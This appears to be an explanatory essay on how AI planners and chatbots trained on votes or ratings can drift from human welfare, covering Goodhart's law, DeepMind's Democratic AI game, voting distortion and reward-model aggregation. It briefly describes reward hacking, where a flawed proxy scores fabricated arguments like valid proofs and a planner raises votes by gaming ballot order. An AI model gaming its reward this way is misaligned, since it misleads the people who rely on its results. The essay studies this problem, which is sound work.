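# How Maximising Human Approval Can Diverge from Human Welfare: AI Planners, Votes and Ratings

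## Approval, preference and welfare

An AI system that sets rules, divides resources or answers questions for people needs some measure of how well it is doing. Designers often use those people's approval, expressed in votes, thumbs-up or ratings. Approval is usually decent evidence that a rule or an answer serves people well. But it can diverge from their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them, and training a system to maximise approval can increase the divergence.

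A planner is any system that sets rules, allocations or answers for others and that its designers train to score well on some objective. Suppose five people each pay 20 coins into a shared fund, and an AI planner must choose between two rules for paying it out. Under the first, everybody gets 20 coins back. Under the second, three people get 24 each, the other two get 4 each, and the remaining 20 coins are spent on running the scheme. Everybody votes for the rule that pays them more. The designers score the planner only by the votes it wins, so it picks the second rule, which wins by three votes to two. The planner has worked as designed, but the group has lost 20 coins overall, and two of its members have lost 16 each.

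The unequal rule may not benefit the majority either. If the two losers stop paying in next month, the fund falls to 60 coins, and a fifth of that again goes on running the scheme. Even if the three winners split the remaining 48 coins among themselves, they get 16 each, less than the equal rule gave them. They probably would not have voted for the unequal rule if they had seen these sums.

### What a vote is evidence of

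"What people want" can mean four things that are easy to confuse: what they approve of when asked, what they choose when the choice has consequences for them, what they would want if they understood those consequences, and what is good for them. One of the five may endorse the equal rule in a survey because it seems the decent answer, then leave for a group whose rule pays her more. A smoker may know exactly what smoking does and still want to smoke, and whether that is good for the smoker depends on what welfare is.

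Philosophers have three standard accounts of welfare. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Preference theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, though many count only informed wants, since a want based on a mistake seems a poor guide to welfare. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Only the preference account links approval to welfare fairly directly, and even then a vote covers only the options on the ballot and reflects only what the voter knew. For a hedonist or an objective-list theorist, a vote is at best a report from someone well placed to judge.

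Economists have mostly worked with choices. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes how the meaning of "utility" changed. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used it to mean pleasure and pain, which the paper calls experienced utility. Modern economists use it to mean the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from what the person chooses. The paper calls this decision utility. Economists justified setting experience aside by arguing that nobody can observe another person's pleasure, and that nobody needs to, because rational people who care about pleasure will choose whatever brings them most of it.

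The paper's counterexample is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them, so his decision utility for the two is equal even though one hurts him.

People with normal memories make related mistakes. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter let the water warm to 15°C. Half did the short trial first. When the experimenters let them choose which trial to repeat, 69 percent picked the longer one, though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. In a rerun with 37 new people, 65 percent did so. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people chose between two memories, and that the memory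 of an unpleasant episode depends on its worst moment and its end, and hardly at all on its length.

The follow-up is more informative for anyone who relies on votes. In unpublished experiments, people who chose directly between descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always picked the short one. So laying out the comparison between the same options was enough to change what people chose.

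Kahneman and colleagues also define total experienced utility. Let u(t) be how good or bad a person feels at moment t, with zero as neutral. They assume that adding a neutral stretch to an episode changes nothing, that improving any moment never makes the episode worse, and that swapping one part for a better part improves the whole. These assumptions imply that total utility ranks episodes by the integral ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where v is a function that never decreases, equals zero at zero, and converts momentary feelings to a scale on which they add up. Thirty extra seconds of discomfort cannot raise that total. They suggest that economists might read the total as the quantity a benevolent social planner would maximise, which is a very different objective from maximising votes.

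The experiments used short episodes and passive subjects, and the authors do not hold that pleasure is all that matters. Their measure applies where somebody has already judged that experience is the thing to count. Voting on a new rule, such as a tax policy, also differs from the cold-water experiments because it calls for prediction more than memory. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) is more relevant to voting. It describes two systematic errors in people's forecasts of their own experience: they underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to at the moment. A ballot question may encourage the second error because it directs attention to one thing, almost by design.

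### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Votes and ratings are proxies for welfare. An imperfect proxy may do little harm while people only observe it, but it tends to cause trouble when somebody uses it as a target.

The best-known statement of this came out of British monetary policy. In 1971 the UK authorities changed how they managed money and credit, with results that the economist Charles Goodhart described as troublesome in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Central banks in several countries were then starting to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had until then tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 could account for some of that, but Goodhart's later paper,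 *Goodhart’s law* (2018), adds that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that governments had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that an observed pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant the line as a joke, and he says it rested on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

He gives two reasons for the collapse. People whose behaviour the authorities are trying to control change it to meet the target. The authorities, having announced the target, are also tempted to change their own conduct or overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. A company that advertises its system's approval ratings faces much the same temptation.

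The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law about social statistics, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that he arguably did so before Goodhart. Campbell wrote that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities.

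Many people in central banks, schools and universities know about the target and respond to it. An AI planner can run into Goodhart's law without such people, because training itself optimises for the target. This is one reason to separate the mechanisms involved, as Manheim and Garrabrant do. They describe a goal, a proxy for it, and a regulator who selects options that score high on the proxy or acts to raise it. They distinguish four ways the proxy can fail.

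In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. If people vote on a hundred rules, the one with the most votes probably had a lucky turnout as well as real merits. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, treats this as the most benign variant and the hardest to avoid. The top-scoring option is still the best choice, but its expected value is lower than its score suggests.

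In the extremal variant, very high scores can occur under unusual conditions, where the normal relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Rules with 60 percent support might mostly be sensible, while a rule with 99 percent support might empty the fund to pay everyone a bonus today. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about AI agents, points out that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

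Causal failures occur when an action raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Contented people tend to vote yes, but a planner that lists its own rule first on the ballot may gain yes votes without making anybody more content. In adversarial failures, somebody with different aims exploits the measure, as when a faction learns that votes decide the payout and signs up its friends to vote. Garrabrant regards such adversaries as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark.

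*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the post, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The historical objection is fair, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussions. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. For example, polling more voters reduces random error but does not correct a ballot that favours whichever rule is listed first.

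### Why designers use approval anyway

Designers know all this but still use approval, mainly because they have no direct measure of welfare. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that qualities such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm. Maier, Maier and David (2025) likewise argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that broad human goals are difficult to state precisely in mathematics.

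Training a chatbot still requires a numerical score. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts those preferences. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to raise the reward model's score for the chatbot's answers. Wang and colleagues call such a proxy misspecified when it does not preserve the true objective's ranking. They expect this to happen because the procedure reduces many concerns to a single score. In their example, a flawed proxy gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

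There is also a reason that has more to do with politics than with measurement. A designer who writes down a formula for welfare has to decide how much equality matters against the total, or whether a pleasant life beats an accomplished one, and then applies the answer to people who may reject it. Many designers would rather not impose their own values in this way. Asking people hands at least part of the decision back to them, and draws on what they know about their own circumstances, which is often more than the designer knows. (Whether votes also have an authority of their own, apart from what they show about welfare, is a separate question.)

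Approval is a reasonable place to start. Wang and colleagues observe that a high score on the proxy goes with real quality early in training, and that problems appear as optimisation gets stronger. The link between a person's life and the planner's score can break in four main places.

Approval can diverge from welfare for four reasons. First, a vote records which option a person prefers but not by how much, so in the shared fund, three people who each gained 4 coins outvoted two who each lost 16. Second, a planner under strong pressure to win votes is more likely to reach the unusual rules for which votes and welfare diverge. Third, people can only judge what they see, understand and remember, and the three winners did not foresee the fund shrinking. Fourth, a planner's decisions can change the people who judge it. Maier and colleagues note this of recommendation systems, whose suggestions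 alter users' behaviour over time and therefore the data the systems learn from. When approval of such a system rises, its designers may have improved it, or its users may have changed to suit it.

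## How an AI planner was trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a planner directly on approval. They asked groups of four people to play an investment game for real money, and used reinforcement learning to find a way of dividing the proceeds that players would vote for. They made votes the planner's only objective because people disagree about what a fair division is, and the researchers did not want to impose their own views. The game also records how many coins each player ends up with, so the votes can be compared with players' earnings.

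### The investment game

One of the four players, the head player, receives 10 coins at the start of every round. The other three, the tail players, all receive the same amount, which can be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins. Endowments range from [10, 10, 10, 10] to [10, 2, 2, 2]. Players are assigned their positions at random and keep them for the whole session.

Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and how many to keep. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a redistribution scheme then pays all of it out to the four players. If player i has an endowment of eᵢ coins, contributes cᵢ and receives a payout of yᵢ, the player's return is yᵢ + eᵢ − cᵢ. Each contributed coin leaves the group 0.6 coins better off, so the group earns most when everybody contributes everything. Whether the contributor also gains depends on the scheme.

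Each session began with ten practice rounds in which the four players shared the fund equally. They then played ten rounds under each of two "referees", the planner and a rival scheme, in an order that the researchers varied. Nobody told the players how either referee would divide the fund, so they had to work it out from their payouts. After these rounds, they voted for the referee they would rather play under again and played four more rounds. The session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8, including a bonus that depended on the coins earned.

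### The schemes it had to beat

Koster and colleagues chose three baseline schemes that correspond loosely to positions in political philosophy. Let C be the total that the four players contribute, let ρᵢ = cᵢ/eᵢ be the fraction of their endowment that player i contributes, and let P be the sum of the four fractions. The last two columns below show the returns for one round with endowments of [10, 4, 4, 4].

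| Scheme | Payout to player i | Returns if everyone contributes everything | Returns if the head player contributes nothing and the tail players everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 1.6 × C/4 | head 8.8, each tail 8.8 | head 14.8, each tail 4.8 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 × cᵢ | head 16, each tail 6.4 | head 10, each tail 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.6 × C × ρᵢ/P | head 8.8, each tail 8.8 | head 10, each tail 6.4 |

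Under the strict egalitarian scheme, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin he or she contributes, so each player earns most by keeping everything and sharing in what the others contribute. The libertarian scheme removes that temptation by returning each player's own contribution with 60 percent added, but it preserves the inequality they started with. Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices and not for their starting position, so their scheme pays players according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. A tail player who contributes all 4 coins gets as much as a head player who contributes all 10. If everyone contributes everything, the head player starts with 10 coins and ends with 8.8. By contributing nothing instead, the head player gains 1.2 coins and each tail player loses 2.4.

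Players' behaviour roughly matched these calculations. In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian scheme and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian scheme, tail players quickly learned to contribute, but head players did not increase their contributions, and they gave less when the others were poorer. This makes winning votes difficult for a planner, because three of the four voters are tail players but the head player may hold most of the money, 10 coins out of 16 in the most unequal condition.

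### Training on simulated players

Reinforcement learning takes far more games than real people could play at a reasonable cost. Koster and colleagues therefore built virtual players, neural networks that imitate how people play. They used pilot data from about 4,000 people. The study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reports 4,809 ten-round games. After each round, a virtual player received the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players, and produced a probability for each number of coins it might contribute next. Its memory let it use earlier rounds as well. The researchers trained the network to predict real contributions as closely as possible, and tested it on 384 people whose games were not in the training data.

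The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilot experiments the best predictor of a person's vote was relative payout, meaning the payout divided by the endowment. The researchers added this up over the ten rounds under each scheme to get a score R, and set the probability of a vote for scheme A over scheme B at

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B))).

When the two scores are equal, the probability of a vote for A is 50 percent. Suppose a tail player with 4 coins per round receives 2 coins more in total under A than under B. The difference in scores is 0.5, and the probability rises to 67 percent. The same 2 coins raise a head player's probability only to 57 percent, because the formula divides them by an endowment of 10. Tail votes therefore take fewer coins to win, and there are more of them. The researchers report that the planner ended up with a similar scheme when they replaced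 1.4 with a wide range of other values.

The formula counts payouts but not the coins that players keep. Suppose a tail player with 4 coins contributes all of them and is paid 4.4, which adds 1.1 to the score. If the same player keeps all 4 coins under another scheme and is paid 1, the round adds only 0.25. Over ten such rounds, the scores would be 11 and 2.5, and the formula would predict a vote for the first scheme with near certainty. A person who cared only about money would vote for the second, which would leave them with 50 coins instead of 44.

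So the planner's training objective was a proxy for votes, which were themselves a proxy for how well the players did. In this game the omission is probably less serious than it looks, because each extra coin in the fund adds 1.6 coins to total payouts and 0.6 to total returns, so a planner that draws out larger contributions raises both. The planner could still misjudge individuals, and total payouts and returns rise together only because the fund grows. If the fund shrank to 0.8 of what people put in, contributions would still increase total payouts but make the group poorer, and the same voting formula could reward a planner for encouraging them.

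An election also needs an opponent. To find a strong one, Koster and colleagues defined a family of schemes with two settings, v and w:

yᵢ = v × 1.6 × (C/P) × [wρᵢ + (1 − w)ρ₋ᵢ] + (1 − v) × 1.6 × [wcᵢ + (1 − w)c₋ᵢ].

Here c₋ᵢ and ρ₋ᵢ are the averages for the other three players. The setting w determines how far a payout depends on the player's own contribution, and v how far it depends on fractions of endowments instead of coins. Setting w to 1 and v to 0 gives the libertarian scheme, setting both to 1 gives the liberal egalitarian one, and setting w to 1/4 and v to 0 gives the strict egalitarian one. In a simulated tournament among virtual players, the liberal egalitarian scheme beat all the others, though it took only 53.3 percent of votes against the libertarian one. The liberal egalitarian scheme became the planner's opponent during training.

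The planner was another neural network. It took in the endowments and contributions for the current round and produced four shares of the fund that added up to one. It had no memory of earlier rounds, and its design prevented it from favouring a player because of their seat. In each training step, the computer simulated 512 games under the planner and 512 under the liberal egalitarian scheme, paired them up and calculated the probabilities of 2,048 votes. It then adjusted the planner's weights slightly to increase its expected number of votes. The computer repeated this whole step 10,000 times.

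Calculating that direction, the policy gradient, takes some care because players contribute whole coins. A small change in payouts can alter how likely a player is to contribute 3 coins instead of 2, but nobody contributes 2.01. The researchers worked with the expression

S = J + ⊥(J) × Σᵢ Σₜ log p(⊥(cᵢₜ)),

where J is the expected number of votes, cᵢₜ is player i's contribution in round t, and ⊥ tells the software to treat a quantity as fixed when it calculates slopes. The J on its own captures the direct effect of payouts on votes. The rest captures the indirect effect, by shifting the planner towards payouts that make vote-winning contributions more likely. The sum over t starts at round 2, since players make their first contribution before the planner has paid them anything.

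The researchers then froze the network and tested it on new people. They added the new games to their data, improved the virtual players and trained the network again. They repeated this cycle until they had the planner whose results they report.

### What the planner did and how people voted

More than 3,200 people voted between the planner and one of the baselines. The planner won 66.2 percent of the votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 60.8 percent against the libertarian one and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. The last figure may be slightly too high, though the planner won narrowly either way. The published paper reports 951 votes out of 1,744, but the preprint's breakdown by endowment gives 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8 percent, and the larger total fits the paper's total number of participants.

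Because the planner has no memory, the researchers could plot its whole scheme as a relation between contributions and shares. Like the liberal egalitarian scheme, it pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. The main difference is that players who contribute less than about half of their endowment get almost nothing back. Koster and colleagues conclude that people in this kind of game like schemes that penalise free riders. They also found that the planner struck a favourable balance between the group's total return and equality compared with its rivals, although its objective included neither.

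When players had equal endowments, there was no inequality to correct and the libertarian scheme already gave everyone a good reason to contribute, but the planner still beat it. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by members of the same team, explains that the planner overcompensated contributions in this condition, presumably so that players would learn sooner that contributing benefits them.

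The researchers also tested whether they needed human data. They trained a second planner on simulated rational players, each of which knew the scheme exactly and adjusted its contribution after every round to raise its own return. These players voted by the same formula as the virtual players that imitated people. When 736 real people tried both planners, 57.2 percent voted for the one trained on the imitations.

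The planner trained on rational players had learned to pay mostly the tail players and neglect the head player whenever endowments were unequal. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less, including the tail players, who held three of the four votes. With endowments of [10, 2, 2, 2], three tail players who contribute everything without the head player produce a fund of 9.6 coins, or 3.2 each. If the head player also contributed everything, the liberal egalitarian scheme would give each tail player 6.4. With equal endowments, the two planners behaved almost identically and received about the same number of votes, which suggests that the rational model went wrong mainly in predicting how people react to unequal treatment.

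Finally, the researchers compared the planner with human referees. They recruited 61 people who had played the game before, trained them for up to an hour on virtual players, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In games with endowments of [10, 4, 4, 4], 62.4 percent of the players preferred the planner (63.3 percent in the preprint). The human referees gave too little weight to contributions. They gave tail players too little credit for contributing most of the little they had, and were more reluctant than the planner to give the head player a low payout. The referees had the advantage of remembering what each player had done in earlier rounds, but they had practised on three full games and a short refresher, while the planner had trained on millions. The researchers also delayed the planner's decisions to match human reaction times, and it ended up slightly slower than the referees,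 so speed did not explain the result.

### Where modelled and real votes came apart

The planner never trained on a real election. It trained on the formula, so it matters how well the formula predicted what people would do. The preprint gives both sets of votes for the contest with the liberal egalitarian scheme:

| Endowments | Planner's share among virtual players | Planner's share among real people |
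|---|---|---|
| [10, 10, 10, 10] | 51.9% | 64.5% (240 of 372) |
| [10, 8, 8, 8] | 51.5% | 51.1% (186 of 364) |
| [10, 6, 6, 6] | 51.6% | 58.2% (191 of 328) |
| [10, 4, 4, 4] | 51.0% | 51.8% (172 of 332) |
| [10, 2, 2, 2] | 51.3% | 43.5% (162 of 372) |

The planner narrowly won the virtual players' vote in every condition. Among real people, its vote share varied by 21 percentage points across conditions, and it lost in the most unequal one. The published paper charts the vote share for each condition, but its text combines the two most unequal conditions, which gives the planner 47.4 percent of the vote, and describes the two schemes as equally good alternatives there.

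Chance could explain some of the gap. With equal endowments the libertarian and liberal egalitarian schemes are identical, because dividing everyone's contribution by 10 changes nobody's share. The two contests in that condition were therefore in effect the same experiment on different people, yet the planner won 64.5 percent of the vote in one and about 60 percent in the other. Differences of 4 or 5 points can evidently arise by chance. The shortfall under [10, 2, 2, 2] was nearly 8 points. The planner's 43.5 percent there would be about 2.5 standard errors below an even split if all 372 votes were independent, but only about 1.2 if the four members of each group always voted alike. The true figure is somewhere in between, so the evidence for a real loss is suggestive but not certain. There is stronger evidence that the formula underestimated the planner's popularity under equal endowments,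 because the planner did better than predicted in both contests. Against the libertarian scheme, the planner did better with real people than with virtual ones in all five conditions.

A shortage of data does not obviously explain the loss, because the pilot experiments included 322 games under [10, 2, 2, 2], nearly as many as the 326 under [10, 4, 4, 4], where the prediction was off by less than a point. Simulations suggested that the liberal egalitarian scheme was already optimal under [10, 2, 2, 2], which would have left the planner little room to improve on it. The omission of kept coins may have contributed, but the study did not test this.

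To look for other influences on votes, Koster and colleagues ran regressions on relative payout, absolute payout in coins and the group's total contributions. Only relative payout predicted votes against all four rival schemes, including the planner trained on rational players. Absolute payout also predicted votes against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian schemes. Against those two schemes, people also favoured the planner for reasons that none of these variables captured. Total contributions had no significant effect against any scheme. Models that added inequality and other players' payouts fitted less well.

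They also asked players seven questions after the vote, such as which referee was fairer, which was better for everyone and which encouraged collaboration. Every answer except the one about leniency predicted the vote, but the answer about which referee would lead to "you individually doing better" was by far the best predictor. The researchers conclude that people voted mostly, though not exclusively, out of self-interest. Some players may have been justifying a vote they had already cast, but the finding fits the payout data.

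### Why the votes were fairly good evidence

That judgement was probably good in most cases, because the experiment made it easy. Players spent ten rounds under each referee before they voted, long enough for a head player to get discouraged and stop contributing, and for the tail players to notice their payouts shrinking. After each round a screen showed everyone's return, including the coins they had kept. A tail player who had only read that the fund would go mostly to tail players might well have voted for the planner trained on rational players. Koster and colleagues leave open whether people would have responded differently to a description of the schemes.

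The vote also affected the players, because a lottery weighted by their four votes chose the referee for the last four rounds. Each vote added exactly 25 percentage points to a referee's chances, whatever the other three players did, so no vote was wasted and no player could gain by voting against their real preference. Few elections work this way, and a thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer usually changes nothing for the person who gives it.

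Most real decisions are harder to judge than those in the game, where everything that mattered to the players' earnings happened within half an hour and came in coins. The people who benefited from redistribution were also in the majority, and the researchers acknowledge that the same method could elsewhere favour a majority at a minority's expense. In a summary for DeepMind's website, Koster and colleagues suggest that learning from votes may make AI systems less likely to adopt unsafe or unfair policies. The results support the narrower claim that votes can guide a planner well when people have experienced the alternatives and will live with the one they choose.

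Members of the team have also trained planners without votes. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner for a similar game that maximised the players' average return, and that planner outperformed standard schemes with real people too. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) uses a different game, with a fund that can run out. The paper lists the choice to maximise votes among the "simplifying assumptions" of the earlier work. Its own planner maximises total return over the whole game, which it calls the group's actual long-term welfare.

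### Starting from a random scheme

In the original method, the researchers chose the family of schemes from which the planner's opponent came, and decided that relative payout would stand in for a vote. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed both choices. Its planner started by dividing the fund at random and improved only by competing against copies of itself.

In each cycle, groups of four played two ten-round games under the same version of the planner, with the same endowments, and voted for the game they preferred. The two games differed only in how people happened to play, but some games went better than others, which gave the researchers enough to learn from. They used the data to train new virtual players, including a model that predicted votes from every endowment, contribution and payout in the game instead of using a fixed formula. They then trained the planner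 to win simulated elections against itself and tested the improved version with new people. They stopped after seven cycles, when further training no longer won noticeably more votes from the virtual players. The process involved 1,656 people, cost about $40,000 and used roughly a quarter as many games as the original study.

The final planner ended up with much the same scheme as the original. It paid people according to the fraction of their endowment that they contributed, and it gave free riders less as training went on. For instance, suppose the endowments were [10, 8, 8, 8], the head player contributed nothing and the tail players contributed 2 coins. The planner gave the head player about 17 percent of the fund after four training cycles and 6.1 percent after seven. The two planners had very different starting points, so their similarity is some evidence that the scheme reflects what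 players of this game like, and not just the researchers' choice of opponent or voting formula.

The planner won 54.3 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian scheme, almost the same share as before. But the sample was smaller, so the result was less clear than the original and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06). The planner still got at least half of the votes at each level of inequality.

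The experiment also showed why a single round of data collection may not be enough. Each generation of virtual players predicted people's behaviour less accurately as the planner moved on to later versions, because people contributed and voted differently under the new schemes. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, because designers need a good model of people to find a good scheme but can only learn how people behave under that scheme by putting it in place. Designers can get around this by repeating the cycle, provided that people are willing to live under the early versions. A random scheme costs players a few coins in a game with small stakes, but the losses could be much greater with taxes or benefits. Balaguer and colleagues restrict their method to settings where it is safe to try unfinished policies on people.

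## What a vote count leaves out

Suppose players in the investment game knew exactly what each scheme would pay them and voted honestly for the one that paid them more. A planner that maximised their votes could still make the group worse off, because a vote count shows how many people prefer a scheme but not how much each of them gains or loses. It also leaves out everyone who does not vote.

### Two schemes that win by three votes to one

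The table below compares three schemes under the most unequal endowments, [10, 2, 2, 2]. Under the libertarian scheme, every player does best by contributing everything. The other two schemes, M1 and M2, are invented, and the contributions in the table are assumed. M1 gives the tail players part of what the head player's coins earn, and the head player responds by contributing only half. M2 pays the head player nothing, and the head player contributes one coin.

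| | Libertarian | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head player's contribution | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Each tail player's contribution | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fund after growth | 25.6 | 17.6 | 11.2 |
| Head player's payout | 16 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Each tail player's payout | 3.2 | 4 | 3.73 |
| Head player's return | 16 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Each tail player's return | 3.2 | 4 | 3.73 |
| Total return | 25.6 | 22.6 | 20.2 |
| Sum of the logarithms of returns | 6.26 | 6.52 | 6.15 |

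If players vote for whichever scheme pays them more, M1 and M2 each beat the libertarian scheme by three votes to one, but the group ends up with less money both times. Under M1, each tail player gets 0.8 coins more and the head player gets 5.4 less. Under M2, each tail player gets about 0.53 more and the head player gets 7 less.

Whether the group has also lost welfare depends on how much a coin is worth to different people. If it is worth the same to everyone, welfare can be measured by the total return, and both votes reduced it. But an extra coin probably does more for someone who has few. A common way to allow for this is to add up the logarithms of the players' coins, which gives equal weight to equal percentage gains. A tail player's rise from 3.2 coins to 4 then counts as much as the head player's rise from 16 to 20. By this measure M1 is an improvement and M2 is a loss. Someone who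 cares only about the poorest players would favour both, since the tail players gain each time. The vote is three to one in every case, so we cannot tell from the count which of these judgements is right.

Whichever measure is used, M2 also has the problem that all four players earn more under M1. M1 would therefore beat M2 unanimously in a direct vote. But a planner that competes only against the libertarian scheme wins three votes with either, so maximising votes does not favour M1. The tail players' gains from M2 are also unlikely to last, because a head player who gets nothing for contributing will probably stop, as real head players did under the planner trained on rational players. Each tail player then gets 3.2 coins, the same as under the libertarian scheme, but the head player has 10 instead of the 16 that scheme would give.

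### What noisy votes reveal

Koster and colleagues trained their planner on voting probabilities instead of strict majorities. For a single round of the example, their formula gives each tail player a 64 percent chance of voting for M1 over the libertarian scheme and the head player a 19 percent chance, so M1's expected vote share is about 52 percent. For M2, the chances are 59 and 10 percent, and the expected share is about 47 percent.

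So M2 narrowly loses, although three of the four players prefer it. The head player has a lot to lose and almost always votes against it, while the tail players gain so little that they often vote against it too. Noisy votes therefore carry some information about how strongly people feel, which a strict majority discards.

Much of that information is lost when the formula is applied to payouts added up over ten rounds, as the researchers applied it. If contributions stayed the same throughout, every difference would be ten times as large and the tail players' votes would be almost predictable. M1 would get about 75 percent of the vote and M2 about 73 percent. Training a planner on those votes would do little to steer it away from M2.

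### Distortion

A ranked ballot shows which options a voter prefers, but not by how much. *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced a measure of how much welfare a voting rule can lose as a result. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio between the total welfare of the best option and that of the option the rule picks. A rule with a distortion of 1 always picks the best option, while a rule with a distortion of 2 may pick one that provides half the total welfare.

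Majority voting between two options has a distortion of 3 if each voter's utilities for the two options add up to one. If n people vote and option a wins, at least n/2 of them prefer a, and each of those people values it at 1/2 or more, so a's total welfare is at least n/4. All the utilities add up to n, so option b's total welfare is at most 3n/4, and therefore at most three times a's.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), gives an example that reaches this limit. Half of the voters barely prefer *a* and value both options at about 1/2, while the other half value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. The vote is tied, and if the tie-break favours *a*, the group gets about a third of the welfare it could have had. The possible loss shrinks as the majority grows. If a fraction *s* of the voters choose the winner, the same reasoning shows that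 the best option provides at most (2 − *s*)/*s* times the winner's welfare, which is 5/3 for a vote of three to one.

Without some limit on utilities, a single voter could care a million times more than everyone else, and the ratio could be arbitrarily large. But making each person's utilities add up to one is also a decision about how to compare people. If we rescale each player's returns in the example this way, M1 beats the libertarian scheme by 2.07 to 1.93, and M2 loses to it by 1.98 to 2.02. Using logarithms led to the same verdicts, and someone who thinks every coin counts equally would reject the one for M1.

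Losses can be much greater with more options. Under plurality, where the option with the most first choices wins, the distortion grows with the square of the number of options. Anshelevich and colleagues report that only rules that pick winners partly at random can make it grow more slowly.

The Borda count, which uses the whole ranking, does even worse by this standard. On each ballot, it gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose half the voters rank A first and B last, the other half do the reverse, and everyone puts C second and D third. C gets 2 points per ballot, while A and B average 1.5, so C wins. If voters care only about their first choice, C has no value to anybody. Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that there is no limit to how bad the Borda winner can be.

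### How training on preferences counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that training a reward model on many people's pooled comparisons, as chatbot developers usually do, amounts to a voting method called the Borda count. With unlimited data covering all pairs of answers equally, the model ranks each answer by how often, on average, people prefer it to the alternatives. The data do not record who made each comparison, so the model's scores do not show whether an answer matters a great deal to a few people or slightly to many.

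One example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college. If 80 percent of customers prefer other content, information about the grant wins only a fifth of its comparisons, however much it matters to the rest.

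Pooling sometimes works. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from some unusual distributions, the Borda count ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. This condition might roughly hold for small differences of taste in writing style, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where one option divides people much more sharply than the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

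The same problem arises when people judge answers by different standards. In one widely used dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these data and tested them on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful behaviour. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7 percent of the prompts, compared with 25.1 percent for a model trained on both halves.

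### When comparisons are noisy

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied distortion to AI systems trained on preferences. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and prefers answer x to answer y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(x) − u(y)))).

The number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. When β is near zero, they choose almost at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose that answer.

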